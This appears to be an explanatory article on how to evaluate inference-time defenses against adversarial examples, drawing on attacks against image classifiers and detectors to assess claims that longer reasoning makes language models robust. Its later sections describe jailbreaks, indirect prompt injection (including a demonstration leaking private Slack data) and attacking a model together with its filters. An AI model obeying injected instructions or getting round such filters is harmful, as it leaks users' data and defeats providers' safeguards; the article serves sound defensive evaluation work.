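# Testing defenses that compute at inference time: what attacks on image classifiers teach about reasoning models

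## Test-time defenses in vision and the claim made for reasoning models

A test-time defense protects a machine learning model from hostile inputs by doing extra computation on each input while the model is in use. Researchers have built many such defenses for image classifiers since about 2017. Some clean an image before it reaches the classifier, and others adjust the classifier itself. A related claim, in circulation since 2025, is that language models are harder to attack when they reason for longer before answering. Most of the vocabulary for judging such claims comes from the work on images.

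### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values, scores each of a fixed set of classes, and predicts the class with the highest score. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that deep networks misclassify certain images that look no different from ordinary ones. These images, called adversarial examples, have been altered on purpose to make the model misclassify them.

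The formal condition has three parts, which Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, set out as follows. Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, and $y$ its correct class. A perturbation $\delta$ is a successful attack if

$$\arg\max_k f(x+\delta)_k \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

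The predicted class must be wrong, the perturbation's norm must be at most the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, and the result must still be a valid image. The most common norm is $\ell_\infty$, the largest change to any single value in the image.

The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, is 8/255. Image files typically store each color value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. With this budget, an attacker can raise or lower every color value by up to 8, or about 3% of the range. Some papers work on the 0–255 scale and write the same budget as $\epsilon = 8$.

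Changes this small can matter because their effects add up across many input values. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, illustrated this with a linear score $w^\top x$. If the attacker shifts each of the $n$ input values by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a budget of 8/255 raises the score by about $96m$. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because its contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

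The budget is a narrow convention. It is justified on the grounds that a small enough change to a picture doesn't change its true class, so any change in the prediction is an error. Real attackers have no reason to stay within the budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede this but defend the convention as a minimum test, because a model that fails within the budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. They claim no more for a model that passes than that it holds up within the budget.

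An evaluation also has to specify what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the output changes with each input value. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the outputs, which may be a full set of scores or just the winning class. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) complained in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that authors use these terms for slightly different settings, so a careful paper states exactly what access the attacker has. When a classifier has a test-time defense, Croce and colleagues assume the white-box attacker also knows the defense's procedure and the weights of any helper network, but not the state of the random number generator.

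### Robust accuracy and why weak attacks flatter

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Ideally, an image would count as safe only if no perturbation within the budget could make the model misclassify it. Nobody can check every perturbation, so researchers run an attack that searches for one that causes an error, and count the images on which the search fails. It may fail because no such perturbation exists or because the search was poor. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack overestimates it.

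A larger random sample of test images brings an estimate of ordinary accuracy closer to the truth, but it doesn't correct for an attack that searches badly for adversarial examples. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap between the model's true worst-case loss and the loss that the attack reaches. High obscurity means that many adversarial examples exist and the attack misses them.

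The standard white-box search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use it in this form:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $L$ for the loss, which is large when the model does badly on the correct class. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to change each color value to make the prediction worse. The attack takes a step of size $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then pulls back any value that has left the budget. The attack repeats this many times, often from a random starting point inside the budget. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$.

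Mądry and colleagues' results show how much measured robustness depends on the attack. One of their CIFAR-10 networks classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. With a budget of 8/255, the same network's accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps, so the drop came from better search. Because even 45.8% is only an upper bound on the network's robustness, the one-step figure alone would overstate it by at least ten percentage points.

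That network owed its resistance to adversarial training, which uses the attack as part of the training procedure. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\leq\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation that most increases the network's loss on this image, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the perturbed images with their correct labels. Adversarial training is among the few defenses that have held up under stronger attacks, but it needs much more computation than normal training and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Its protection also depends on which perturbations the developer thought to train on.

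### Defenses that react to each input

An adversarially trained network is still a static model. Its weights are fixed after training, and it treats every input the same way. Test-time defenses drop that restriction. Croce and colleagues call them "adaptive test-time defenses". Here "adaptive" describes the defense, whereas an "adaptive attack" is one designed with knowledge of the defense and aimed at the whole defended system. Croce and colleagues sort the defenses into two families.

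Input purification changes the image and leaves the classifier as it is. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known example, DiffPure. It first adds random noise to the image, enough to drown out a small perturbation but not enough to hide what the picture shows. A diffusion model, which is a generative model that has learned to turn noise into images step by step, then removes the noise, and the classifier receives the reconstruction. Other purifiers need no generative model. One that Croce and colleagues studied takes two gradient steps on the image to raise the classifier's confidence in its first guess.

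Model adaptation changes the classifier's parameters or internal activations in response to the input. *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2021) does this with dent, short for defensive entropy minimization. The entropy of a prediction, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes and low when it puts most of it on one. For each batch of test images, dent adjusts a small set of parameters in the network's normalization layers to lower the entropy, then resets them before the next batch. An attack pushes an image toward the boundary between two classes, and lowering the entropy is meant to push the prediction away from that boundary. The families of defenses can overlap, since dent also tunes a smoothing filter on the input.

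Among the nine defenses that Croce and colleagues examined, the fastest doubled the time needed to classify an image and the slowest multiplied it by more than 500.

Researchers had several reasons to think the extra computation might be worthwhile. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization* (2023) identifies the main benefit of purification as not having to retrain the classifier. Nie and colleagues say that a purifier can protect against attacks its developers never saw, because they train it without reference to any particular attack or classifier. Optimization at test time had also helped with a related problem, making classifiers more reliable on images with natural corruptions.

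Wang and colleagues argue that static defenses lose because the attacker can refine a perturbation against a fixed model for as long as necessary. With dent, they argue, the model changes after each new version of the attack arrives, so the attacker's gradient is always out of date. They call this the "last move advantage".

Whether the defender really has the last move depends on what the attacker can work out beforehand. A white-box attacker who knows the update rule can run it too, and can look for a perturbation that still works after the update. Wang and colleagues cite a 2011 analysis in which Evans and colleagues found moving defenses like this promising in principle but cautioned that they might not work in practice. When Croce and colleagues retested the nine defenses in their study (dent was not among them), all nine were less robust than their developers had reported, and four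 lost more than half of their reported robust accuracy.

### Reasoning models and the attacks on them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this use of extra computing power inference-time scaling and credit it with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. A model's inference compute is the computation it uses to answer one input. For a reasoning model, this depends mostly on the length of the chain of thought, and developers can raise or lower it without changing the weights.

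Attacks on language models mostly take two forms. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its own rules, for instance by giving instructions for a crime when its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is usually the user. In a prompt injection, the user may be the victim: the attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model follows them instead of doing the user's task. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this indirect prompt injection, and also includes direct prompt injection, in which a user types the instructions in. In a 2024 demonstration, a security firm placed instructions in a public channel of the workplace chat service Slack and got Slack's AI assistant to leak confidential data from private channels.

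*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's messages, fetched web pages and its own earlier reasoning as one continuous string. Labels mark who wrote which part, but nothing physically separates instructions from data, which makes prompt injection possible. NIST compares the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old weakness in which a database runs commands that an attacker has hidden in form entries.

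Text has no natural counterpart to the 8/255 limit on pixel changes. An attacker can often add whole paragraphs, so researchers describe what the attacker can do in other terms, such as prompt length or number of attempts. They also tend to report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or targets on which the attacker reaches the goal. A weak attack makes this rate too low, just as it makes accuracy under attack too high in vision, and in both cases the defense looks stronger than it is.

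### The claim of 2025

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, January 2025) reports experiments at OpenAI that subjected two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, to a variety of attacks while varying how long the models reasoned. In many cases, though with important exceptions, the attack success rate tended toward zero as inference compute grew. The researchers only let the models reason for longer, without training them against these attacks or telling them what kind of attack to expect. OpenAI (2025), in a summary under the same title, called the evidence preliminary and suggested that the approach could help even against unforeseen attacks.

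The lead author, Wojciech Zaremba, also co-wrote the 2013 paper on adversarial examples, and the new paper discusses the earlier attempts in vision. A key difference, he and his colleagues argue, is that the vision methods need to know something about the attacker's possible perturbations, while longer reasoning does not. That description fits some of the vision methods but fits others badly. Nie and colleagues made no assumption about the form of the attack when they designed DiffPure, and Wang and colleagues presented dent as independent of the attack's norm and budget. A better-founded difference is that longer reasoning also improves a model's ordinary answers, so developers have reason to pay for it anyway.

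Both approaches leave the model's trained weights unchanged (though dent temporarily adjusts a few), use extra computation on each input, and are presented as protection against attacks in general. The evidence for both is a count of how often particular attacks failed. That count can rise because fewer inputs defeat the model, or because the same inputs still defeat it but the attacks have become worse at finding them. For test-time defenses in vision, the second explanation was very often the correct one. Which explanation is correct when a language model reasons for longer, and what would an evaluation have to include to show it?

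## Treating the defense and the model as one system to attack

An evaluation must first choose which function to attack. If a defense transforms an input $x$ into $p(x)$ before passing it to a model $f$, the defended system computes $f(p(x))$, and its adversarial examples are the inputs that make this composite function go wrong. An attack computed on $f$ alone looks for the errors of a different function. If its perturbations fail against the defended system, that shows only that $p$ disrupts perturbations not designed to withstand it.

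### A worked example

Suppose the classifier $f$ outputs "positive" when $x_1 + 9x_2 > 0$ and "negative" otherwise. The input (0.5, 0) scores 0.5, so $f$ labels it positive. The purifier $p$ multiplies $x_2$ by 0.7 in each of 20 steps and leaves $x_1$ unchanged. Because $0.7^{20} \approx 0.0008$, the purifier removes almost all of $x_2$.

Without the purifier, the smallest perturbation that changes the label is the straight-line distance (the $\ell_2$ norm) from the input to the line where the score is zero:

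$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1^2 + 9^2}} \approx 0.055 .$$

It consists almost entirely of a change to $x_2$, which has nine times the weight of $x_1$.

A naive evaluator keeps that direction and lengthens the perturbation until it gets through the purifier. A perturbation of length $t$ lowers $x_1$ by $0.1104t$ and $x_2$ by $0.9939t$, and the purifier then removes nearly all of the change to $x_2$. The purified input scores

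$$0.5 - 0.1104t - 9(0.0008)(0.9939)t \approx 0.5 - 0.1176t ,$$

which reaches zero only at $t \approx 4.25$.

An attacker who targets the defense and the model as one system starts from that system's decision rule, $x_1 + 9(0.7^{20})x_2 > 0$, or roughly $x_1 + 0.0072x_2 > 0$. The distance to this boundary is 0.50. The attacker ignores $x_2$ and lowers $x_1$ directly.

| Test | Perturbation needed | Apparent gain from the purifier |
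|---|---|---|
| Attack on $f$, no purifier | 0.055 | none |
| Attack on $f$, then passed through the purifier | 4.25 | 77 times |
| Attack on $f(p(x))$ | 0.50 | 9 times |

The purifier helps, but far less than the naive test suggests. At any budget between 0.50 and 4.25, the input would pass that test even though it isn't safe.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) reports the same kind of error with a real network and a defense nearly as simple. The defense blurs the image by replacing each pixel with the average of the 3×3 block around it. Blurring neutralized 80% of the adversarial examples that only just fooled the network, and perturbations had to be three times larger to still work after blurring. But the blur is just another layer at the front of the network, and when Carlini and Wagner attacked $F(\mathrm{blur}(x))$ as a single network, the perturbations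 didn't need to be any larger than without the blur.

AID-purifier, one of the nine defenses that Croce and colleagues retested, shows both possible outcomes. It uses an auxiliary network trained to distinguish perturbed images from clean ones, and alters each incoming image so that this network is more likely to classify it as clean. The table gives robust accuracy for the static model and for the defended system under two attacks.

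| System and attack | CIFAR-10 ($\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255) | CIFAR-100 (8/255) | SVHN, house numbers (12/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | 49.3% | 23.3% | 10.5% |
| Defended, attack computed on the static model | 56.0% | 32.3% | 62.0% |
| Defended, attack on the whole system | 43.8% | 18.2% | 29.1% |

The purifier made the model less robust on both CIFAR datasets, although the attack on the static model had suggested a gain of seven to nine points. On SVHN the purifier did make the model more robust, but by about 19 points instead of the 52 suggested by the static attack. Even that gain depended on an unusually weak starting model, since Croce and colleagues could get more than 40% robust accuracy on SVHN with ordinary adversarial training.

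AID-purifier's developers had tried an adaptive attack that combined the classifier's loss with the auxiliary network's output. It did no better than the attack computed on the static model. According to Croce and colleagues, an attack built for a defense should beat one that ignores it, so this result is a reason to suspect that the adaptive attack was weak.

Such failures were common even after adaptive attacks had become routine. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defenses, although nearly all of the developers had attempted an adaptive evaluation. Often the developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the full defense, including any pre-processing, or a function close to it, and adding extra terms to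 the loss only when necessary. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also requires an adaptive attack to come after the defense is completely specified, so developers who then change the defense need a new attack.

### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

A detector tries to recognize and reject adversarial inputs, without having to work out their correct class. The attacker must fool both the detector and the classifier with the same image. Many researchers expected this to favor the defender.

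Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection schemes from seven papers under three assumptions about the attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the parameters of both the classifier and the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters or the exact training data.

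Their attack searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier choose a particular wrong class. They therefore judged a defense mainly by distortion, the average $\ell_2$ size of the successful perturbations. A good defense would increase the distortion until people could see the perturbation. They tested on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of handwritten digits.

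| What the scheme does | Zero-knowledge attacker | Perfect-knowledge attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a class for adversarial images to the classifier | Detects 98.5% on MNIST | Always succeeds; distortion rises from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Runs a second network on the image | Detects 98% on MNIST | Always succeeds; 2.05 to 2.31 |
| Runs a second network on the classifier's inner layers | Detects 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Succeeds; 0.169 to 0.227 |
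| Checks the image's minor principal components | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds by changing only the major components |
| Lets the classifier use only the major components | No separate test | Less robust than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Checks principal components of inner layers | Detects 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | Not needed |
| Compares a set of images statistically with natural ones | Fails on both datasets | Not needed |
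| Checks whether last-layer features are typical of the class | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on MNIST; 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Measures disagreement when random units are switched off (dropout) | Detects 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds 98% of the time; 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST |
| Blurs the image | Neutralizes 80% of barely successful attacks | Succeeds with no extra distortion |

Some of the detectors had learned to recognize a weak attack or a quirk of the data. The detector on the inner layers caught 99% of the images from two simple attacks, but did much worse against Carlini and Wagner's stronger one. The check on minor principal components worked on MNIST because the pixels around the edge of a digit are almost always exactly zero, and ordinary attacks change them. The difference between normal and attacked images disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no such blank border.

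Five of the ten schemes added no robustness against the perfect-knowledge attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. Dropout was the most effective and raised the distortion an attack needed on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, although people still couldn't see the change.

Hiding the detector's parameters didn't protect the schemes either. To simulate an attacker with limited knowledge, Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of a defended model on different data and attacked the copy. Against the scheme that adds an adversarial class, 98% of the resulting images also fooled the original model. Their average distortion was 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same procedure on an undefended model.

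### The detector as one more class

The scheme with an added class can be attacked directly because it is already a single classifier. Carlini and Wagner showed how to turn a separate classifier and detector into the same kind of object. Let $Z_F(x)_i$ be the classifier's score for class $i$ of $N$, before the scores become probabilities. Let $Z_D(x)$ be the detector's score, which is positive when the detector would reject the image. They defined

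$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & i \leq N \\ (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & i = N+1 . \end{cases}$$

Class $N+1$ means "rejected". Suppose the classifier's highest score is 7. If the detector's score is 0.5, class $N+1$ gets 10.5 and wins, so the system rejects the image. If the detector's score is −0.5, class $N+1$ gets 3.5 and the system returns the classifier's own choice. (The construction relies on the highest class score being positive.)

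An attacker can now treat $G$ as an ordinary network. To make it choose a wrong class $t$, the attacker minimizes

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} G(x')_i - G(x')_t,\; 0\Big).$$

The second term reaches zero only when $t$ scores at least as high as every other class, including "rejected", so one loss covers both getting the input classified as $t$ and avoiding rejection. The constant $c$ balances success against a small perturbation, and no single value works well if the loss varies over several orders of magnitude. Carlini and Wagner chose the formula for $G$ partly to avoid this variation.

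The attack still failed against the dropout detector, which caught 60% of the adversarial images. That detector measured disagreement using probabilities, whose scale varies far more than that of the raw scores, and gradient descent made little progress. Carlini and Wagner then sampled several versions of the network, each with different units switched off, and looked for an image that all of them would assign to class $t$. If the versions agree, the detector doesn't flag the image. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have overestimated the detector's robustness.

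Many later evaluations used a simpler formula, the classifier's loss plus a constant $\lambda$ times the detector's score. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why this can fail. The search may use its limited perturbation budget to keep lowering a detector score that is already low enough, while the classifier still gives the correct answer. They call this perturbation waste. The right value of $\lambda$ differs between images and can change during a single search.

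Their remedy is to change the image until the classifier makes the intended mistake, then change it to fool the detector, returning to the classifier whenever it stops making the mistake. A refined version removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. Against four detectors, these two methods reduced the protected classifiers' accuracy to 0% and made the detectors do worse than random guessing. One detector's developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time. With the same budget, and with the detector set to reject 5% of clean images, the new attack succeeded every time.

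Tramèr and colleagues describe another way to meet both goals. The attacker picks a natural image from a different class and perturbs the original until the classifier's internal features for it match those for the chosen image. The classifier then tends to give the wrong class, and a detector that relies on those features is unlikely to flag the input.

Combining several detectors doesn't change the attacker's problem much, because the attacker can still treat the combination as one function. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tests attacks on combinations of weak detectors and finds that the combinations are not significantly more resilient than the individual detectors.

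### Detector evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Recent detector papers often attack the classifier and detector together. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) presents a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. Under a joint white-box attack, the detector alone had a robust accuracy between 20.7% and 23.4%, with a threshold that rejects 5% of clean inputs. The attack used a weighted sum with three values of $\lambda$. Trying several values is better than trying one, but perturbation waste can still occur at each of them, so the true robust accuracy may be lower.

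*USAD* (2026) uses an attack that simply maximizes the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic, with equal weight on both. *GraphRectify* (2026) likewise devotes its final evaluation to attacks that try to cause misclassification and evade detection at the same time.

The strongest reported results assume a restricted attacker. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports detection between 84% and 90% under an adaptive attack, lower than against attacks that ignore the detector. The attacker knows the architecture but not a secret string of bits that the detector depends on, so the result doesn't show what happens if the string leaks.

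Testing a defense on attacks not used in training is useful, but it doesn't show whether the defense withstands an attacker who targets it. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on PGD examples and reports strong results on four other attacks. None of the four is designed to evade the detector, so they represent Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacker. The paper therefore includes a separate detector-aware evaluation. *Learning to Verify* (2026) similarly warns that a detector may look effective against fixed attacks but fail once the attacker's objective includes the detector's score.

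### What a detector's claim implies

Attacks can show that a detector fails, but they can't easily show whether an impressive result is believable. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a robust detector can be turned into a classifier that is robust to perturbations half as large. This gives a way to check a detector's claimed robustness without a new attack.

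Call a detector robust on an image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it classifies $x$ itself correctly and, for every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct class or rejects. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that never rejects. Given a possibly perturbed input $\hat{x}$, the new classifier proceeds as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a class, return that class.
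2. If it rejects, search all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and return the class it gives there.
3. If there is no such input, return a random class.

Suppose the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat{x}$. The original $x$ is within the search area and the detector accepts it, so the search always succeeds. Any input $x'$ that it finds is at most $\epsilon/2$ from $\hat{x}$, and therefore at most $\epsilon$ from $x$. The detector gives the correct class to every input it accepts within that distance, so the returned class is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

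The converse also holds. Tramèr turns a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$ by rejecting any input that has a differently classified neighbor within $\epsilon/2$. This direction has a greater drawback, because the new detector's accuracy on clean images falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One CIFAR-10 detector's results amounted to at least 75% robust accuracy with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.9. This implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that budget, 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Most of the developers had tested only against fixed attacks. One team used an adaptive attack on MNIST, but claimed robustness at a budget larger than the average distance from a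 digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget can replace one digit with another.

Defenses with mathematically proven robustness closely fit the predicted relationship. On CIFAR-10, a classifier of this kind reached 39% against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a detector reached 37% at 8/255.

Nobody can run the classifier in this reduction, because searching every input within $\epsilon/2$ is intractable for a neural network. A defender could therefore accept Tramèr's theorem but reply that robust classification is easy with unlimited computation and hard only in practice, so a good detector wouldn't be surprising. Tramèr answers that nobody knew how to turn extra computation into robustness, whereas there was evidence that a lack of training data was holding classifiers back. His construction needs no more data than the detector did, only more computation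 at inference.

The 2025 claim for reasoning models also rests on inference-time compute, and newer theory makes the defender's reply harder to dismiss. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that, on some tasks with many valid answers, a defense that computes further after seeing the input is strictly stronger than any fixed model the defender could publish with the same training budget. In one of its results, the attacker may use about as much computation as the defender used for training, far more than the defender uses for the final answer. But the proof assumes several cryptographic tools and uses tasks built for the purpose, so it shows that inference compute can increase robustness in principle but leaves open whether a longer chain of thought does so on real requests.

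Tramèr's check doesn't transfer directly to language models, because it needs a distance limit on the attacker and text has no natural one. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the computing power of the filter and the model. It proves, again under a cryptographic assumption, that for some models no prompt filter much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. In the proof, the harmful instruction is hidden in a puzzle that takes a fixed amount of time to solve, long enough that the model can solve it but the filter can't. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, but the result gives a specific reason to evaluate a fast filter together with the slower model behind it.

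### The boundary for a reasoning model

For a reasoning model, the system to attack includes every step from the prompt to the answer. A filter may first check the prompt. The model then writes a chain of thought, which the provider may hide from the user. While reasoning, the model may call tools, and the web pages or files they return become part of its input, which gives an attacker another way in. Finally, the model writes an answer, which an output filter may block.

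An attack's success has to be defined by what leaves this system. A jailbreak succeeds only if the harmful answer reaches the user. It fails if the prompt gets past the input filter but the model refuses, or if the output filter stops the harmful answer. "Blocked" corresponds to the extra class in $G$, which the attack must avoid while still obtaining the harmful answer. A prompt injection may do its damage through a tool call, such as sending an email to the attacker, before the model has written a final answer for a filter to inspect.

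In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) successfully attacked language models together with their filters, and they recommend giving human testers the details of every defense in the system. The chain of thought is part of the system to attack even if the attacker can't read it, because the attacker's text still influences what the model writes there.

To measure what longer reasoning contributes, an evaluator should keep the filters and tools the same, vary only the inference compute, and develop a new attack on the whole system at each setting. Testing long reasoning with prompts that worked against short reasoning is equivalent to passing an attack on $f$ through the purifier, which gave 4.25 in the worked example when the correct answer was 0.50.

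## Running transfer and query attacks first to expose gradient masking

PGD, the obvious attack to run on a defended system as a whole, needs a gradient that leads toward inputs the system gets wrong. In gradient masking, a defense spoils that gradient without removing those inputs.

Uesato and colleagues point out that gradient masking is easy to produce. Suppose a developer replaces a classifier's probabilities with 1 for the winning class and 0 for the rest. The classifier still makes the same decisions, so every adversarial example still works. But a tiny change to the image almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. An evaluator who ran only PGD would wrongly conclude that the attacker can do nothing.

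*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways in which a defense's design masks gradients. A non-differentiable operation or numerical instability can leave the gradient missing or wrong. Randomness can make the gradient from one run inaccurate for the next. A long iterative computation can make the gradient vanish or explode. Test-time defenses often iterate, add noise or both. Nine defenses presented at a 2018 conference claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and seven of them relied on masked gradients. Attacks designed to get around the masking broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

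### Warning signs in the results

Some attacks should always do at least as well as others, so an evaluator can often spot masking in results that a paper already reports. *Obfuscated Gradients* and the checklist by Carlini and colleagues give these signs:

| Result | Why it suggests a faulty attack |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative attack | The iterative attack should improve on a single step, so it has probably become stuck |
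| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | A white-box attacker has all the black-box attacker's information and more |
| An unlimited budget doesn't bring success to 100% | The attacker could simply substitute an image of another class |
| A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | It permits every perturbation that the smaller budget permits |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed | A search with a useful gradient should do better than guessing |

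An attacker who may change every color value by half the range can turn any image plain gray, and no classifier can then do better than guess, so the budget doesn't have to be unlimited. For random sampling, Carlini and colleagues suggest a few hundred thousand samples on each of about a hundred images.

They also recommend comparing attacks image by image, since averages can hide failures. Uesato and colleagues did this for an adversarially trained network and got roughly the results an evaluator should see when the gradients are sound. The network's robust accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under a gradient-free attack, and only 0.2% of images resisted PGD but not the gradient-free attack.

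The first sign, a one-step attack beating an iterative one, applies only when both attacks run directly on the system under test. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) computed perturbations on one network and tried them on others. On the original network, a one-step attack succeeded 49.2% of the time and its iterative version 99.6%. Against a classifier protected by DiffPure, the one-step attack succeeded 15.8% of the time and the iterative version 8.7%. The iterative attack did worse because it had fitted its perturbations too closely to the first network, so the result is not evidence about DiffPure's gradients.

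### Three checks that avoid the defense's gradient

If an attack that never uses the defended system's gradient beats the white-box attack, the white-box result overstates the defense's robustness. The evaluator can run three such attacks before working out how to differentiate the defense.

A transfer attack takes the least compute because it needs only one run of the defense per image. If perturbations computed on the static model succeed, they show conclusively that the defense is vulnerable, but their failure proves little, as the AID-purifier results showed. Carlini and colleagues recommend using a source model as similar as possible to the defended one, and perturbations that the source model misclassifies with high confidence. Perturbations that fool several source models at once transfer better still.

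Score-based search queries the defended system and uses the scores it returns for each class. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use a simple random search:

1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image, each with randomly chosen color changes of plus or minus the full budget.
2. Pick a square at a random position and choose a new sign for the change to each color channel within it.
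3. Query the classifier. Keep the new square if it reduces the correct class's lead over the runner-up, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the classifier makes a mistake or the queries run out.

SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), the gradient-free attack that Uesato and colleagues used, estimates a slope instead. It moves all the pixel values a short distance in a random direction $v$, then the same distance in the opposite direction, and compares the two losses. The average of many comparisons gives the direction of the next step. Because the moves have a finite length, SPSA can detect a trend that the gradient at a single point does not show. PixelDefend, a purifier that uses a generative model to make images look more typical, had 75% robust accuracy against the strongest attack in its developers' evaluation. SPSA on the whole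 system reduced this to 10%.

The label-only attack *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) uses just the predicted class to search for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest. It considers only directions that raise or lower each pixel value by the same amount. RayS starts with one direction, flips the signs in a block of the image, and queries the classifier at the shortest distance that has changed the label so far. If the label is still correct, the new direction is no better and RayS drops it after one query. Otherwise, a binary search finds the new, shorter distance to the boundary. The blocks get smaller as the search continues, and the attack succeeds if the distance falls within the perturbation budget.

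Chen and Gu tried RayS on five static CIFAR-10 models, each trained with a different form of adversarial training, using up to 40,000 queries per image. The table gives robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances robustness against ordinary accuracy.

| Training method | PGD, 100 steps | Best white-box attack | Best score-based attack | RayS |
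|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 50.6% | 50.6% | 50.9% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 55.3% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1% | 57.9% | 58.2% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 46.9% |

White-box attacks were the strongest against the first two models, as they should be. The other three models seemed more robust than these two under PGD but turned out to be less robust. Score-based search did not reveal this, because its results almost matched those of the best white-box attack. Chen and Gu attribute the match to the loss functions that both kinds of attack use, which can be a poor measure of how close an image is to being misclassified. RayS measures the distance to the decision boundary instead. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) also found signs of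 gradient masking in the feature scattering and adversarial interpolation models, using SPSA as its black-box attack.

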